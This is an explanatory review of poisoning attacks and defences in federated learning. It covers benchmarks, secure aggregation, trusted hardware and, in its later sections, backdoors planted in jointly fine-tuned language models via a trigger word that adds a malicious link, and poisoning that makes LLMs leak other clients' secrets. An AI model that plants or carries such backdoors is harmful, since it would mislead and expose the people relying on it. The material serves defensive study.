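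This problem arises only if the clients add the noise before sending their updates. If the server adds it after filtering, the filter still compares updates without noise. Sameera and colleagues do not say which they did or how much noise they used, so it is hard to tell whether the test was demanding. They conclude that differential privacy does not seriously impair learning. To show that, they would have to run the same attack with and without noise, but for the tests in their main tables, they do not mention the setting in which attackers poison half of their examples.

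### What the experiments leave out

Sameera and colleagues report how well the models performed but not which clients GShield rejected, which is the biggest gap in their reporting. They write that it detected malicious and low-quality updates in each round, but they don't give the share of malicious updates it caught or the share of honest ones it rejected. Recall is only indirect evidence of either. A filter that rejected half of the honest clients every round could still produce a model with high recall if the other half held enough source-class examples, even though the rejected clients would contribute nothing to the model.

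GShield's experiments tested the filters only under attack. The other filters' low scores are therefore ambiguous, because a filter can damage a model by itself, as Krum and the median did in the *EnCAgg* tests. Krum's 36% recall on CIC-Darknet2020 may be low because the attackers got past it, or because it kept choosing clients with no examples of the source class. The attack success rate, the share of source-class examples that the model assigns to the attacker's target class, would help distinguish the two explanations.

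Sameera and colleagues also did not test plain averaging under attack. They trained an undefended model without attackers to decide how many rounds to use. It is therefore unclear how much harm the label flipping would have done without a filter. On Fashion-MNIST, where every filter kept recall above 80%, it may have done very little harm. Plain averaging might also have matched some of the filters, as it did in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*.

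Anyone repeating the experiments would have to guess several settings. Sameera and colleagues do not name the source and target classes, describe the networks they trained, or say how many attackers Krum was set to tolerate or how many values the trimmed mean removed. That last setting can decide the outcome. With 12 malicious clients among 50, a random draw of 25 contains six of them on average, but in about one round in ten it contains fewer than four or more than eight. A trimmed mean that removes six values from each end would have more attackers than it can handle in over a third of the rounds.

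The tests never included attackers in the safe rounds, so they do not show how well GShield works when its main assumption fails. They also do not cover any attack outside its threat model.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments, or a comparison that includes GShield, in the year since the paper came out. *SRFed* (2026), which proposes another defence for non-IID data, tested seven methods against label flipping, including the median and FoolsGold but not GShield. Biscotti, one of the seven, did badly because honest clients' models differed so much from one another that it removed some of them. GShield could fail in the same way, which is another reason to measure how many honest clients it rejects.

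Sameera and colleagues list adaptive and colluding attackers, other types of attack and an updated benign profile as future work, but not attackers in the safe rounds. A test of such attackers could follow *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026), which makes 20% of clients malicious from the first round and includes label flipping, model replacement and "A Little Is Enough".

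## Testing many defences under the same conditions

Researchers who propose a defence usually pick the attacks, datasets and rival methods for their own tests, as Sameera and colleagues did for GShield. This makes results hard to compare, because a higher score may come from an easier test. In February 2025, Zhang and colleagues released FLPoison, a benchmark that runs many defences against the same attacks. It includes all four filters that Sameera and colleagues compared with GShield, but not GShield itself, which came out ten months later.

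### How FLPoison works

FLPoison combines 15 attacks, 17 defences, two image datasets, two ways of training and two ways of dividing the data, for a total of 2,040 settings. The datasets are MNIST and the harder CIFAR-10. Clients take either one training step per round or many, as in federated averaging. The data are divided among clients either IID or using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5, and every client takes part in every round. A few settings gave no result; for example, FoolsGold failed to run on CIFAR-10.

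Eight of the attacks are untargeted model poisoning, meant to lower overall accuracy. The other seven are targeted. Zhang and colleagues count all seven as data poisoning in their results, although only label flipping and a simple backdoor work purely through the data. The other five also interfere with training or the update. The benchmark's comparison of model poisoning with data poisoning is therefore largely a comparison of untargeted with targeted attacks.

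### Results against model poisoning

The table shows the model's accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight model-poisoning attacks and both ways of training. DnC is a filter that removes the updates furthest out in the direction of greatest variation.

| Defence | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 94.4 | 89.6 | 74.1 | 70.1 |
| DnC | 96.4 | 70.3 | 75.9 | 63.9 |
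| FLAME | 90.2 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 59.9 |
| Median | 88.9 | 56.0 | 71.6 | 66.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.9 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 58.8 |
| Krum | 71.2 | 45.7 | 69.8 | 50.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 73.9 | 44.3 | 63.4 | 60.2 |
| Plain average | 73.2 | 51.8 | 60.5 | 54.0 |

DnC, FLTrust and FLAME were the three best defences on CIFAR-10 with IID data. With non-IID data, FLAME dropped from second place to seventh, and only FLTrust stayed near its earlier level. On non-IID MNIST, Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging.

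*GuardFed* (2025) says this weakness arises because the filters rely on honest updates being alike, and that methods that check updates against clean data hold up better. FLTrust is one such method, but it had an advantage in the benchmark because its server had clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data.

The number of training steps per round also mattered a lot. On non-IID CIFAR-10, DnC rose from 52.3% with one step per round to 75.4% with many, and FLAME rose from 51.7% to 68.0%. The description of GShield is ambiguous about the number of steps, so anyone who rebuilds it could get very different results depending on how they read the paper.

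In a separate test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24 out of 50. Average accuracy under model poisoning fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but only by about 1% with FLTrust and DnC.

Simple attacks were surprisingly effective. On CIFAR-10, sending random noise lowered average accuracy across the defences from 71.2% to 50.3%, a slightly larger drop than the best sophisticated attack caused. "A Little Is Enough" lowered it only to 70.1%, although it had done far more damage in the *EnCAgg* tests. Zhang and colleagues explain that the standard formula for the attack's strength gave too low a value for CIFAR-10. A defence that withstands a well-known attack in a test may therefore have been tested only against a weak version of it.

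### Whether the same defences stop targeted attacks

For the seven targeted attacks, the attack success rate is the more important number. These are averages in percent, so lower is better. Bulyan combines Krum with a kind of trimmed mean.

| Defence | Designed against | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | Model poisoning | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Krum | Model poisoning | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Bulyan | Model poisoning | 27.8 | 11.3 |
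| DnC | Model poisoning | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FLAME | Backdoors | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| FLTrust | Model poisoning | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| Median | Model poisoning | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Norm clipping | Backdoors | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| Trimmed mean | Model poisoning | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Plain average | Nothing | 76.7 | 57.9 |

Some defences against model poisoning also stopped targeted attacks, and on CIFAR-10 Krum and related methods did so better than the methods designed to stop them. The median was among the better defences against model poisoning on CIFAR-10 but hardly reduced the success of targeted attacks there. Norm clipping, which Sun and colleagues had tested specifically against backdoors, made almost no difference on either dataset.

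Krum kept attack success rates low but also reduced the model's accuracy. On non-IID CIFAR-10, the model trained with Krum classified only 49.9% of images correctly under these attacks, compared with 62.3% for plain averaging and 62.0% for Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum was clearly the stronger defence, but Sameera and colleagues compared GShield only with Krum.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two goals into one score by dividing the accuracy under attack by the accuracy without an attack, then adding the share of attacks that fail. A perfect defence scores 2. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72% and 30% of the attacks succeed, the score is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. The best defences scored about 1.8 on IID data and about 1.6 on non-IID data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hardly any robust defence exists for non-IID data.

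### Six common flaws in tests of defences

A benchmark can make every defence face the same test, but the test itself may still be too easy. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on federated defences, also in February 2025, and found six recurring flaws:

| Pitfall | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Datasets on which attacks do little damage anyway | About 30% relied on MNIST |
| Clients with similar data | About 50% used IID data |
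| Slow training methods, which give attackers more time | About 40% used one training step per round |
| Only small federations | Only 24% tested the cross-device setting |
| Naive attacks | About 40% |
| Only overall accuracy, with no results for individual clients | Only 4% reported results per client |

According to the abstract, about 30% of the papers used MNIST alone, but the appendix lists only six such papers (12%) and about 35 that used MNIST at all. The 30% may be MNIST's share of all the datasets the papers used.

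Khan and colleagues then retested three defences: the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier rounds and removes clients whose updates do not fit the prediction. FedRecover repairs a model after an attack by using stored updates to estimate what honest clients would have sent if training had restarted without the attackers. Unless stated otherwise, 20% of clients were malicious and used untargeted model poisoning.

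The results for all three depended on the dataset. With federated averaging, the attack lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by less than one point on MNIST but by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. FedRecover raised an MNIST model's accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the original 92%. Accuracy after recovery was still 19 points below the original on CIFAR-10 and 11 points below on FEMNIST, a set of characters written by thousands of people. In a test with slightly noisy pictures or labels, FLDetector made no mistakes on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST but missed every malicious client on FEMNIST.

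Uneven data made the trimmed mean a much weaker defence, even though it hardly affected training without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1, which makes the data more uneven, reduced accuracy from 88% to 86% without an attack and from 80% to 59% under attack. A stronger attack reduced it further, to 51%.

Faster training can greatly reduce the damage that a defence is meant to address. In the original FedRecover study, an MNIST model trained for 2,000 rounds, and the attack lowered its accuracy from 96% to 81%. With federated averaging, Khan and colleagues reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered it only to 96%. In one test, retraining with honest clients reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 76% for FedRecover with the same amount of communication. FedRecover also needed about 200 gigabytes of stored updates for one of the slow MNIST runs.

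Adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it, have defeated filters that stopped simpler attacks. Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector against such an attacker in 32 combinations of dataset, training method and proportion of malicious clients, and it missed every malicious client in 20 of them. In one MNIST test, it removed 45% of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones. Such errors also affect FedRecover, which relies on a detector to identify which clients to exclude. When the detector misclassified 30% of the honest clients and 30% of the malicious ones, FedRecover reached 67% accuracy on FEMNIST, compared with 82% without an attack.

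Overall accuracy also hid some of the damage. Khan and colleagues showed this by removing 90% of the CIFAR-10 images in every class except one. The attacked model then had an overall accuracy of 48%, higher than the 42.7% on balanced data, because the one large class dominated the overall score. The average of its ten per-class accuracies was only 27%.

The list of naive attacks includes random noise and sign flipping, in which a client reverses its update, yet both did more damage on average in FLPoison than several sophisticated attacks. The two findings are compatible because FLPoison's average includes defences that cope badly with large disturbances. A defence should withstand simple attacks, but doing so is little evidence that it can resist a careful attacker.

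### How GShield's tests compare

The choice of attacks is the biggest weakness in GShield's tests. Sameera and colleagues used only label flipping, which Khan and colleagues list among the simplistic attacks. In FLPoison, label flipping was the weakest of the seven targeted attacks on MNIST and among the weakest on CIFAR-10. The attackers also never responded to GShield by adjusting how many labels they flipped, so its high recall may not hold against attackers who do.

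GShield's tests also used only federations of 50 clients, so they do not show whether it would work with phones that take part only once.

The datasets were a mixed choice. EMNIST-Digits is much like MNIST, and Fashion-MNIST is only somewhat harder. The two network traffic datasets were a useful addition, since most of the 50 surveyed papers concentrated on images. Testing on CIFAR-10 would have made GShield easier to compare with other work.

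Sameera and colleagues tested on non-IID data, but only at α = 0.5. The trimmed mean collapsed between α = 0.5 and α = 0.1, so testing one value is not enough, especially for a method whose main claimed advantage is handling non-IID data. They also give two conflicting descriptions of the clients' training, and whether they avoided slow training depends on which is correct.

The evaluation includes source-class recall, which is better than the usual practice of reporting only overall accuracy. But it includes no results for individual clients, so the model could work poorly for a client GShield keeps rejecting even when average recall is good.

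### The argument that real attackers are too few

All these tests assume that attackers control a sizeable share of the clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that this is unrealistic for large deployments and that simple defences are enough there. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs one of the largest deployments. The other two later took part in the survey of 50 papers, so they do not oppose stricter testing.

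Shejwalkar and colleagues' main example is Google's keyboard, which has about a billion installations. To control 25% of the clients, an attacker would need 250 million phones. Cheap phones at $25 each would cost $6.25 billion, before the cost of breaking into their software and avoiding detection. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to poison the data on at most 0.1% of clients, or to control the updates of at most 0.01%. For the keyboard, 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million. A government could afford that, but it would still have to keep control of the phones for a long time.

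These limits come from earlier surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements of how many devices attackers really control. The argument also depends on several other assumptions:

- The server picks only a small fraction of the clients in each round.
- The provider prevents attackers from creating large numbers of fake accounts.
- Attackers cannot see honest clients' data.
- A client's poisoned dataset is at most 100 times as large as the average honest one.
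- The attack is untargeted, so the damage shows in overall accuracy.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these conditions with up to 34,000 simulated clients. Robust rules, including norm clipping, limited the loss of accuracy to about one point or less. Plain averaging lost more accuracy, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how much. According to the introduction, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by 2 points, and model poisoning by 0.01% lowered it by 10. The results section puts these losses at about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning. If the 10-point figure is right, it contradicts the paper's description of plain averaging as "highly robust". The smaller simulations are also hard to interpret, since 0.01% of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 clients is a tenth of a client.

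Khan and colleagues found stronger support for the argument in a test with about 300,000 clients, each holding the posts of one user of the programming site Stack Overflow. An untargeted attack seriously damaged plain averaging when 20% of the clients were malicious, which would require an attacker to control about 60,000 of them. The attack had no effect when less than 2% were malicious.

The restriction to untargeted attacks matters most for GShield, which defends against a targeted one. Much smaller groups can plant a backdoor. The eight malicious users in the Reddit experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues made up only 0.01% of all users, within the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues call realistic. Their recommendation of norm clipping doesn't apply to targeted attacks either, because clipping barely reduced their success in FLPoison.

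### Ten hospitals and a million phones

The argument is much stronger for a million phones than for ten hospitals. An attacker who controls 0.01% of a million phones has 100 of them. If the server picks 50 phones at random each round, only about one round in 200 includes any of the attacker's phones, and honest phones can repair some of the damage between those rounds. In a group of ten hospitals, a single malicious hospital makes up 10% of the group and takes part in every round.

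In Tolpegin and colleagues' label-flipping experiment, one malicious client in 50 did no measurable harm, but malicious shares of 10% or 20%, equivalent to one or two hospitals out of ten, caused measurable harm.

Shejwalkar and colleagues judge model poisoning impractical in federations of organisations, because banks and hospitals sign contracts, employ professionals to maintain their software, and risk prosecution if they cheat. An outsider would have to break into one and stay there unnoticed throughout training. This is a good argument that a hospital's management is unlikely to sabotage training deliberately. It is weaker for a single dishonest employee who can edit labels, and it does not apply to a labelling company that makes the same mistake in thousands of records, because the hospital's updates could then be wrong without anyone there breaking a contract.

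Their experiments on data poisoning in such federations found no effect, even with plain averaging. But the poison came from a small percentage of the organisations' users, such as individual patients or bank customers. In one example, 50 malicious users were either spread across 50 organisations or all in the same one. Even in the second case, only 2% of the organisations had bad data, compared with 10% when one hospital in a group of ten has it.

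Ten hospitals are easier to audit than a million phones, but they give a filter fewer updates to compare. GShield would have only 45 pairs of updates per round, and one hospital with unusual patients would affect nine of them. The shares of malicious clients in GShield's tests, 10% to 25%, are plausible for a small consortium, but reaching them in a network of phones would take an extremely powerful attacker.

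## Detection when the server cannot see the updates

GShield, Krum, FLAME and FLTrust require the server to see each client's update. Many federations prevent this because an update can reveal the client's training data.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, use the example of a model that predicts the next word someone will type. As in the Reddit experiment on backdoors, a client changes the parameters for a word only if that word occurs in its text. The nonzero entries in an update therefore reveal which words the person recently typed to anyone who sees it.

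Federated averaging needs only the sum of the updates. If the server receives only the sum from several hundred phones, its operator can tell that somebody typed a particular word but not who.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation produces this sum without showing the server any individual update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a version designed for phones, which have slow connections and often drop out.

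Suppose client A has the value 12, client B has 30, and all sums wrap around at 100, so that 142 becomes 42. The two clients agree on a random number that the server does not know, say 77. A adds it and B subtracts it:

| | True value | Mask | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 12 | +77 | 89 |
| Client B | 30 | −77 | 53 (−47, wrapped around) |
| Sum | 42 | 0 | 42 (142, wrapped around) |

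The masks cancel in the sum. Every mask from 0 to 99 was equally likely, so the server cannot learn anything about the 12 from the 89 alone. In a real update, each parameter has its own mask, and every pair of clients has its own set of masks. To send less data, each pair agrees only on a short random seed, and both clients use it to generate the same list of masks.

With only two clients, B could subtract its own 30 from the total and find A's 12. In a large group, nearly all the other clients would have to collude to do this.

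If B's phone loses its connection after A has sent 89, nothing cancels A's mask. The clients prepare for this by splitting their secrets into shares. For example, to share the number 7 among three others, a client picks a line that equals 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x, and gives each of them one of its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can work out the line and recover the 7, but one alone cannot. When a client drops out, the server collects enough shares from the others to rebuild the missing masks and remove them.

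If B's update is only late, the server could read it when it arrives, because it has already rebuilt B's masks. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own. For any given client, the others help remove either the masks it shares with them or its second mask, but never both.

With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit numbers per update, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. Dropouts slow the server considerably. In a test with 500 clients and 100,000 numbers each, the server took 2 seconds if nobody dropped out and 62 seconds if 10% did. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* later reduced the overhead for each client, which now grows much more slowly than the number of clients.

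### What the server can no longer check

In the earlier five-client example, the updates were 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −6. Under secure aggregation, the server gets only their sum, −2, the same total as if all five clients had sent −0.4. It therefore cannot take a median, find the update with the closest neighbours, calculate GShield's similarities or shorten long updates. It can ask clients to shorten their own, but a malicious client may ignore the request.

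Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not check what clients send. If the sum is obviously nonsense, the server can repeat the round with other clients, but it may not notice a client that doubles its update. In 2017 they estimated that proving that even one client's values are in the right range would take more resources than the whole protocol.

### Proving that an update is short

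Four years later, cheaper proofs had made such checks feasible for small models. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, had every client prove that its hidden update stays within a length limit, like the one Sun and colleagues had tested on visible updates. It works like this:

1. The client commits to each number in its update, using its masks as the secret random numbers that keep the commitment private.
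2. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that each number is small and that the whole update is no longer than the limit.
3. The server checks the proofs and adds up the commitments. The masks cancel, so it can recover the sum.

The proof has to cover each number as well as the total length because the arithmetic wraps around. If it wraps at 100, an entry of 50 has a square of 2,500, which wraps to 0, so a huge update could pass as having zero length.

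The server also has to choose a limit on the length of updates without seeing them. In one method, clients report the lengths of their own updates and the server sets the limit at 1.5 times the median, which a few clients reporting false lengths can't move far.

The proofs are slow. For an update with 262,000 numbers, a client needed 157 seconds on a fast computer and 514 on a slower one, and uploaded 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without any protection. These are the results for a CIFAR-10 model with 273,000 parameters and 48 clients:

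| Method | Time per round | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 21 seconds | 86% |
| Limit on total length | about 2,250 seconds | 85% |
| Limit on total length, compressed updates | 208 seconds | 82% |
| Limit on each number, random spot checks | 131 seconds | 85% |

In the last method, the server chooses which numbers to check only after the client has committed to all of them. If 0.5% of the numbers break the limit, a random check of about 3,700 numbers will miss the violation only once in 100 million times, however large the model is. An attack that changes fewer numbers is more likely to go undetected. Spot checks also cannot enforce a limit on the update's total length, since a single unchecked number could make the sum of squares wrap around.

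The limit on update length stopped attackers who tried to replace the model in one round. It also kept backdoors on common inputs below 10% accuracy when one malicious client took part in every round. But it did not stop backdoors on rare inputs, as Wang and colleagues had found with visible updates. With one attacker among 30 clients, a digit model labelled half of the European-style 7s as 1s after 75 rounds. With one attacker among 40, an image model labelled half of the Southwest Airlines planes as trucks after 500 rounds.

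To plant such backdoors, an attacker can train on false labels and otherwise follow the protocol, so every proof is valid. Lycklama and colleagues consider this a minor threat in large deployments, where an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients in order to take part often enough. That argument does not apply to a small group of hospitals.

### Proving that an update passes other tests

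*RoFL*'s speed depends on using proofs about ranges of numbers. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) supports any public test of a single update that can be written as additions and multiplications.

Each client splits its update and its proof into shares and sends one of each to every other client. The clients use these shares to check one another's proofs, and the server combines their findings. The clients then add up their shares of the updates that passed. In the earlier example, the number 7 had the shares 10, 13 and 16. If another client hides a 5 in the line 5 + 4x, its shares are 9, 13 and 17. The sums are 19, 26 and 33, which lie on a line that starts at 12, the sum of the two secrets. The server can therefore rebuild the total without seeing either number.

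Malicious clients may lie about the proofs they check, but an error-correcting code removes their false answers if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. The server can then drop a bad update and continue the round. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues criticise *RoFL* because one bad update spoils its whole sum, so an attacker could force the server to abandon round after round.

A round with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, took 2.4 seconds when each update had 1,000 numbers and 20.5 seconds when it had 10,000. At the larger size, each client transferred 132 megabytes. Most models produce much larger updates, so the researchers compressed them first. Compressing 273,000 numbers to 10,000 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 7%. On three easier datasets, the filters worked about as well as they did on visible, uncompressed updates.

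The four filters in these tests set their thresholds using 10,000 public examples on the server, so the system had the same advantage as FLTrust. One filter limited the length of an update, and another compared the update's direction with that of the previous change to the global model.

GShield does not fit this system because *EIFFeL* tests each update separately against public numbers, while a client's GShield score depends on the other clients' updates in the same round. Replacing those updates with the previous round's change to the global model would make the test possible, but that would be a different method, and nobody appears to have tried it.

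An earlier system, BREA, uses Multi-Krum to compare hidden updates with one another. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that BREA was 18.5 times slower than their own system with 250 clients, and that it reveals the distance between every pair of updates. GShield's table of similarities would reveal the same kind of information, such as which hospitals have similar patients.

*Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) has each client prove that its model is close, in both distance and cosine similarity, to one the server has trained on clean data, rather than comparing clients with each other. The cosine test is weak because the formula compares whole models rather than updates. Suppose the global model is (30, 40), the server's update is (0.3, 0.4) and an attacker's is (−0.3, −0.4). The updates point in opposite directions, but the resulting models,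 (30.3, 40.4) and (29.7, 39.6), have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, so only the distance test could catch this attacker.

### What a valid proof leaves out

A valid proof shows only that an update passed the test, not that the client trained on real data or trained at all. Even proofs of training, which take much more computation, cannot detect false labels.

The test is also public. An attacker can run it before sending anything and adjust the update until it passes.

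*EIFFeL* guarantees that the sum includes the updates of all honest clients, but it counts clients as honest only if their updates pass the test. The fox photographer from the earlier example, whose correct pictures produce an unusual update, could fail the test, and the guarantee would not cover that update. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reason that clients whose updates fail can run the test themselves and would have no incentive to take part.

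### Filtering inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that shields a program from the rest of the computer and from the people who operate the computer. Clients encrypt their updates so that only the shielded program can decrypt them. Because the program can decrypt every update, it could run GShield or any other filter unmodified.

Trusted execution environments are also much faster than proofs. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025) tested federated learning on Intel's TDX with two models and three datasets, and described the overhead as acceptable. On protected graphics chips, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the encrypted connection adds less than 7% overhead when running a language model with 8 billion parameters. By contrast, the proofs in *RoFL* made a round of CIFAR-10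 training at least six times slower.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes the commercial services as joint products of chip makers and cloud operators, so users have to trust both. With *RoFL* and *EIFFeL*, privacy depends on cryptography instead.

Google's Gboard keyboard has moved from secure aggregation towards trusted hardware. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes the older design, which combined secure aggregation with differential privacy. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues expected trusted hardware to become more important in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (June 2023). *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2024) explains one reason for the move. With ordinary federated learning, either each phone must add so much noise that the result gets worse, or users must trust the company to add the noise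 correctly on its server.

The present design comes from Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, a Google paper of September 2026:

1. A phone encrypts its data and uploads them. A service running in trusted hardware controls the keys.
2. The upload is bound to a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it.
3. Those programs run in trusted hardware on Google's servers and train the model with differential privacy.

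Google already uses this system to train Gboard models. The models train faster and are more accurate than under the old system, and outsiders can now verify the stronger privacy guarantees. The system does not fit the usual definition of federated learning because data leave the phone, though only in encrypted form.

Google has used similar systems to compute statistics. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes how Gboard uses software with public source code to find words that are becoming popular. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) use chips from AMD and Intel to study how people use generative AI. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (May 2026) combine trusted hardware with a new secure aggregation protocol.

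Google presents all these systems as protection for users' privacy, not as defences against poisoning. Differential privacy still helps a little because it normally requires a cap on how much any one phone can change the model, but it helps much less against someone who controls thousands of phones.

An operator could add a poisoning filter to the list of approved programs, but the filter would be hard to supervise. If it rejected a hospital in every round, nobody could inspect the updates to find out whether the hospital was dishonest or had unusual patients. The filter would at least have to report how often it rejects each client, and that report would reveal something about the client's data.

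### Voting instead of merging

Cryptography can also hide the training data itself. Each owner splits its dataset into shares and gives them to several servers, which jointly train a model on data that none of them can read. This protects privacy but also hides poisoned examples from anyone trying to screen for them.

*SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) limits the damage from poisoning by keeping the models separate. Each owner trains a model on its own data, and the servers combine only the models' predictions, using cryptography to keep them private. A poisoned dataset therefore corrupts only its owner's model. The method needs less training time and communication than training a single model on secret-shared data, and it withstood backdoor and targeted attacks with up to nine of 20 owners compromised.

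The number of attackers a majority vote can withstand depends on how accurate the honest models are. If nine of 20 models vote for the attacker's answer, at least ten of the 11 honest models must be right for the servers to get the right answer. If each honest model is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and none picks the attacker's answer by mistake, this happens only about 70% of the time. With five malicious owners, only six of the 15 honest models need to be right, and it is almost certain that at least six will be.

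Ten hospitals with large datasets could train useful models separately, but most phones have too little data to do so. Voting also does not help a photographer whose model may be the only one that recognises foxes, because the other models would outvote it every time. Even so, Chaudhari and colleagues report stronger guarantees than existing federated defences offer, including on non-IID data.

### Poison that makes a model leak

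Secure aggregation hides updates from the server, but clients and users still get the finished model, and a malicious client can make that model reveal other clients' data. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, June 2026) demonstrated this.

The researchers trained nine language models, with 82 million to 13 billion parameters, by federated averaging over 80 rounds. Each of the ten clients had 10,000 examples. One client was malicious and tried to extract 100 secrets that the others held, such as made-up Social Security and credit card numbers. It knew what kind of record contained the secrets but never saw them, and after training it could only query the shared model.

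A secret counted as strongly exposed if the model gave it a probability above 50% when prompted with the surrounding text, so a couple of attempts would usually reveal it. Without an attack, 0% to 7% of the secrets were strongly exposed, depending on the model, compared with 83% to 100% when one client was malicious. In a similar test, models that read both images and text leaked details from medical forms.

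Ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the attack. The average score on six standard benchmarks fell by at most 0.6 points for eight of the nine models. The average for the ninth, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, fell from 52.8% to 49.0%, although the paper describes the scores as essentially unchanged.

Secure aggregation would not have prevented the leak, because the server would still have received the same average. It would also have hidden the malicious update from any filter that might have caught it. This gives hospitals a reason to consider privacy and protection against poisoning together.

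In a separate test on one small model without a federation, differential privacy stopped the poisoned model from producing the secret directly. Al Mamun and colleagues say a second way of querying the model defeats this protection, but it ranked the true secret first only when there was so little noise that the formal privacy guarantee was infinitely weak. With the strongest guarantee they tested, the secret was among the top 100 candidates but not the top 50. Differential privacy therefore offered real protection here, but the model with the strongest guarantee was much worse at predicting text.

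## Poisoning in jointly trained language models

Organisations that want a shared language model can save a lot of work by fine-tuning an existing one on examples of instructions and good answers. Researchers call this federated instruction tuning when each organisation, or client, keeps its examples to itself. A model with 7 billion parameters is too large to send back and forth every round, so the clients usually leave its original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of 16.8 million parameters, the adapter might consist of two thin tables, A and B, with 16,384 parameters each. The product of A and B has the same shape as the original table, and the model adds it to that table. Each client sends only A and B.

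### Poison inside honest clients

The filters described so far look for dishonest clients. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied a federation in which every client is honest but some of their training data is poisoned. Companies collect their users' conversations, pay crowdworkers for examples and download public datasets. Anyone who contributes to these sources can add poisoned examples without joining the federation.

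The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models across ten clients on two sets of general-knowledge questions. The poisoned examples taught the models to add a malicious link to an answer whenever the question contained a trigger, which could be as ordinary as the word "Firstly". When 10% of the training data was poisoned, with the poisoned examples spread across all the clients, the attack worked on 93% to 99.5% of test questions. With 2%, it still worked more than 70% of the time, so a small amount of poisoned data was enough to create a backdoor, as in the 250-document experiment.

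Krum and FreqFed, a filter that compares the frequency content of updates, kept the attack success rate close to zero when fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but both failed above that share.

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, March 2026), by a larger team that includes the same three researchers, proposes a defence. In one of its tests, 25 clients each hold 200 examples, 20 of them poisoned. All 25 updates push the model towards the same backdoor, so any update Krum selects is poisoned. GShield, which also accepts or rejects whole updates, would learn its benign profile from poisoned ones. Even if a filter did reject a client, it would discard 180 clean examples along with the 20 poisoned ones.

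The Krum defence left the attack success rate at 74% or higher in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and attack. In two of the other three, the attack succeeded less than half the time even without a defence.

### How ProtegoFed finds single examples

ProtegoFed removes individual examples instead of clients. It runs once, before training starts:

1. Each client calculates a separate gradient for every example, using only the B table of one adapter in the model's last layer. It then converts these gradients into frequencies.
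2. The client reduces each result to two numbers and groups the examples with two clustering methods. It keeps whichever grouping separates the examples more clearly. If neither does so well enough, it treats all its data as clean.
3. It sends the server the average of its largest group, calculated from the full gradients rather than the two numbers.
4. The server groups these averages, takes the largest group, and sends the average of that group back to everyone.
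5. Each client adds this global average to its own examples as an extra point and groups them again. It trains only on the examples that end up in the same group as the extra point.

The conversion in the first step is a discrete cosine transform, which describes a list of numbers as a mixture of slow and fast waves. The list (5, 5, 5, 5) never changes, so it becomes (10, 0, 0, 0), with everything in the slowest wave. The list (5, −5, 5, −5) changes sign at every step, so it becomes about (0, 3.8, 0, 9.2), which is mostly the fastest wave. Earlier research found that models learn backdoors faster than their main task, and as lower-frequency patterns, because a backdoor maps many different inputs to a single output. Zhao and colleagues expect gradients to show the same difference.

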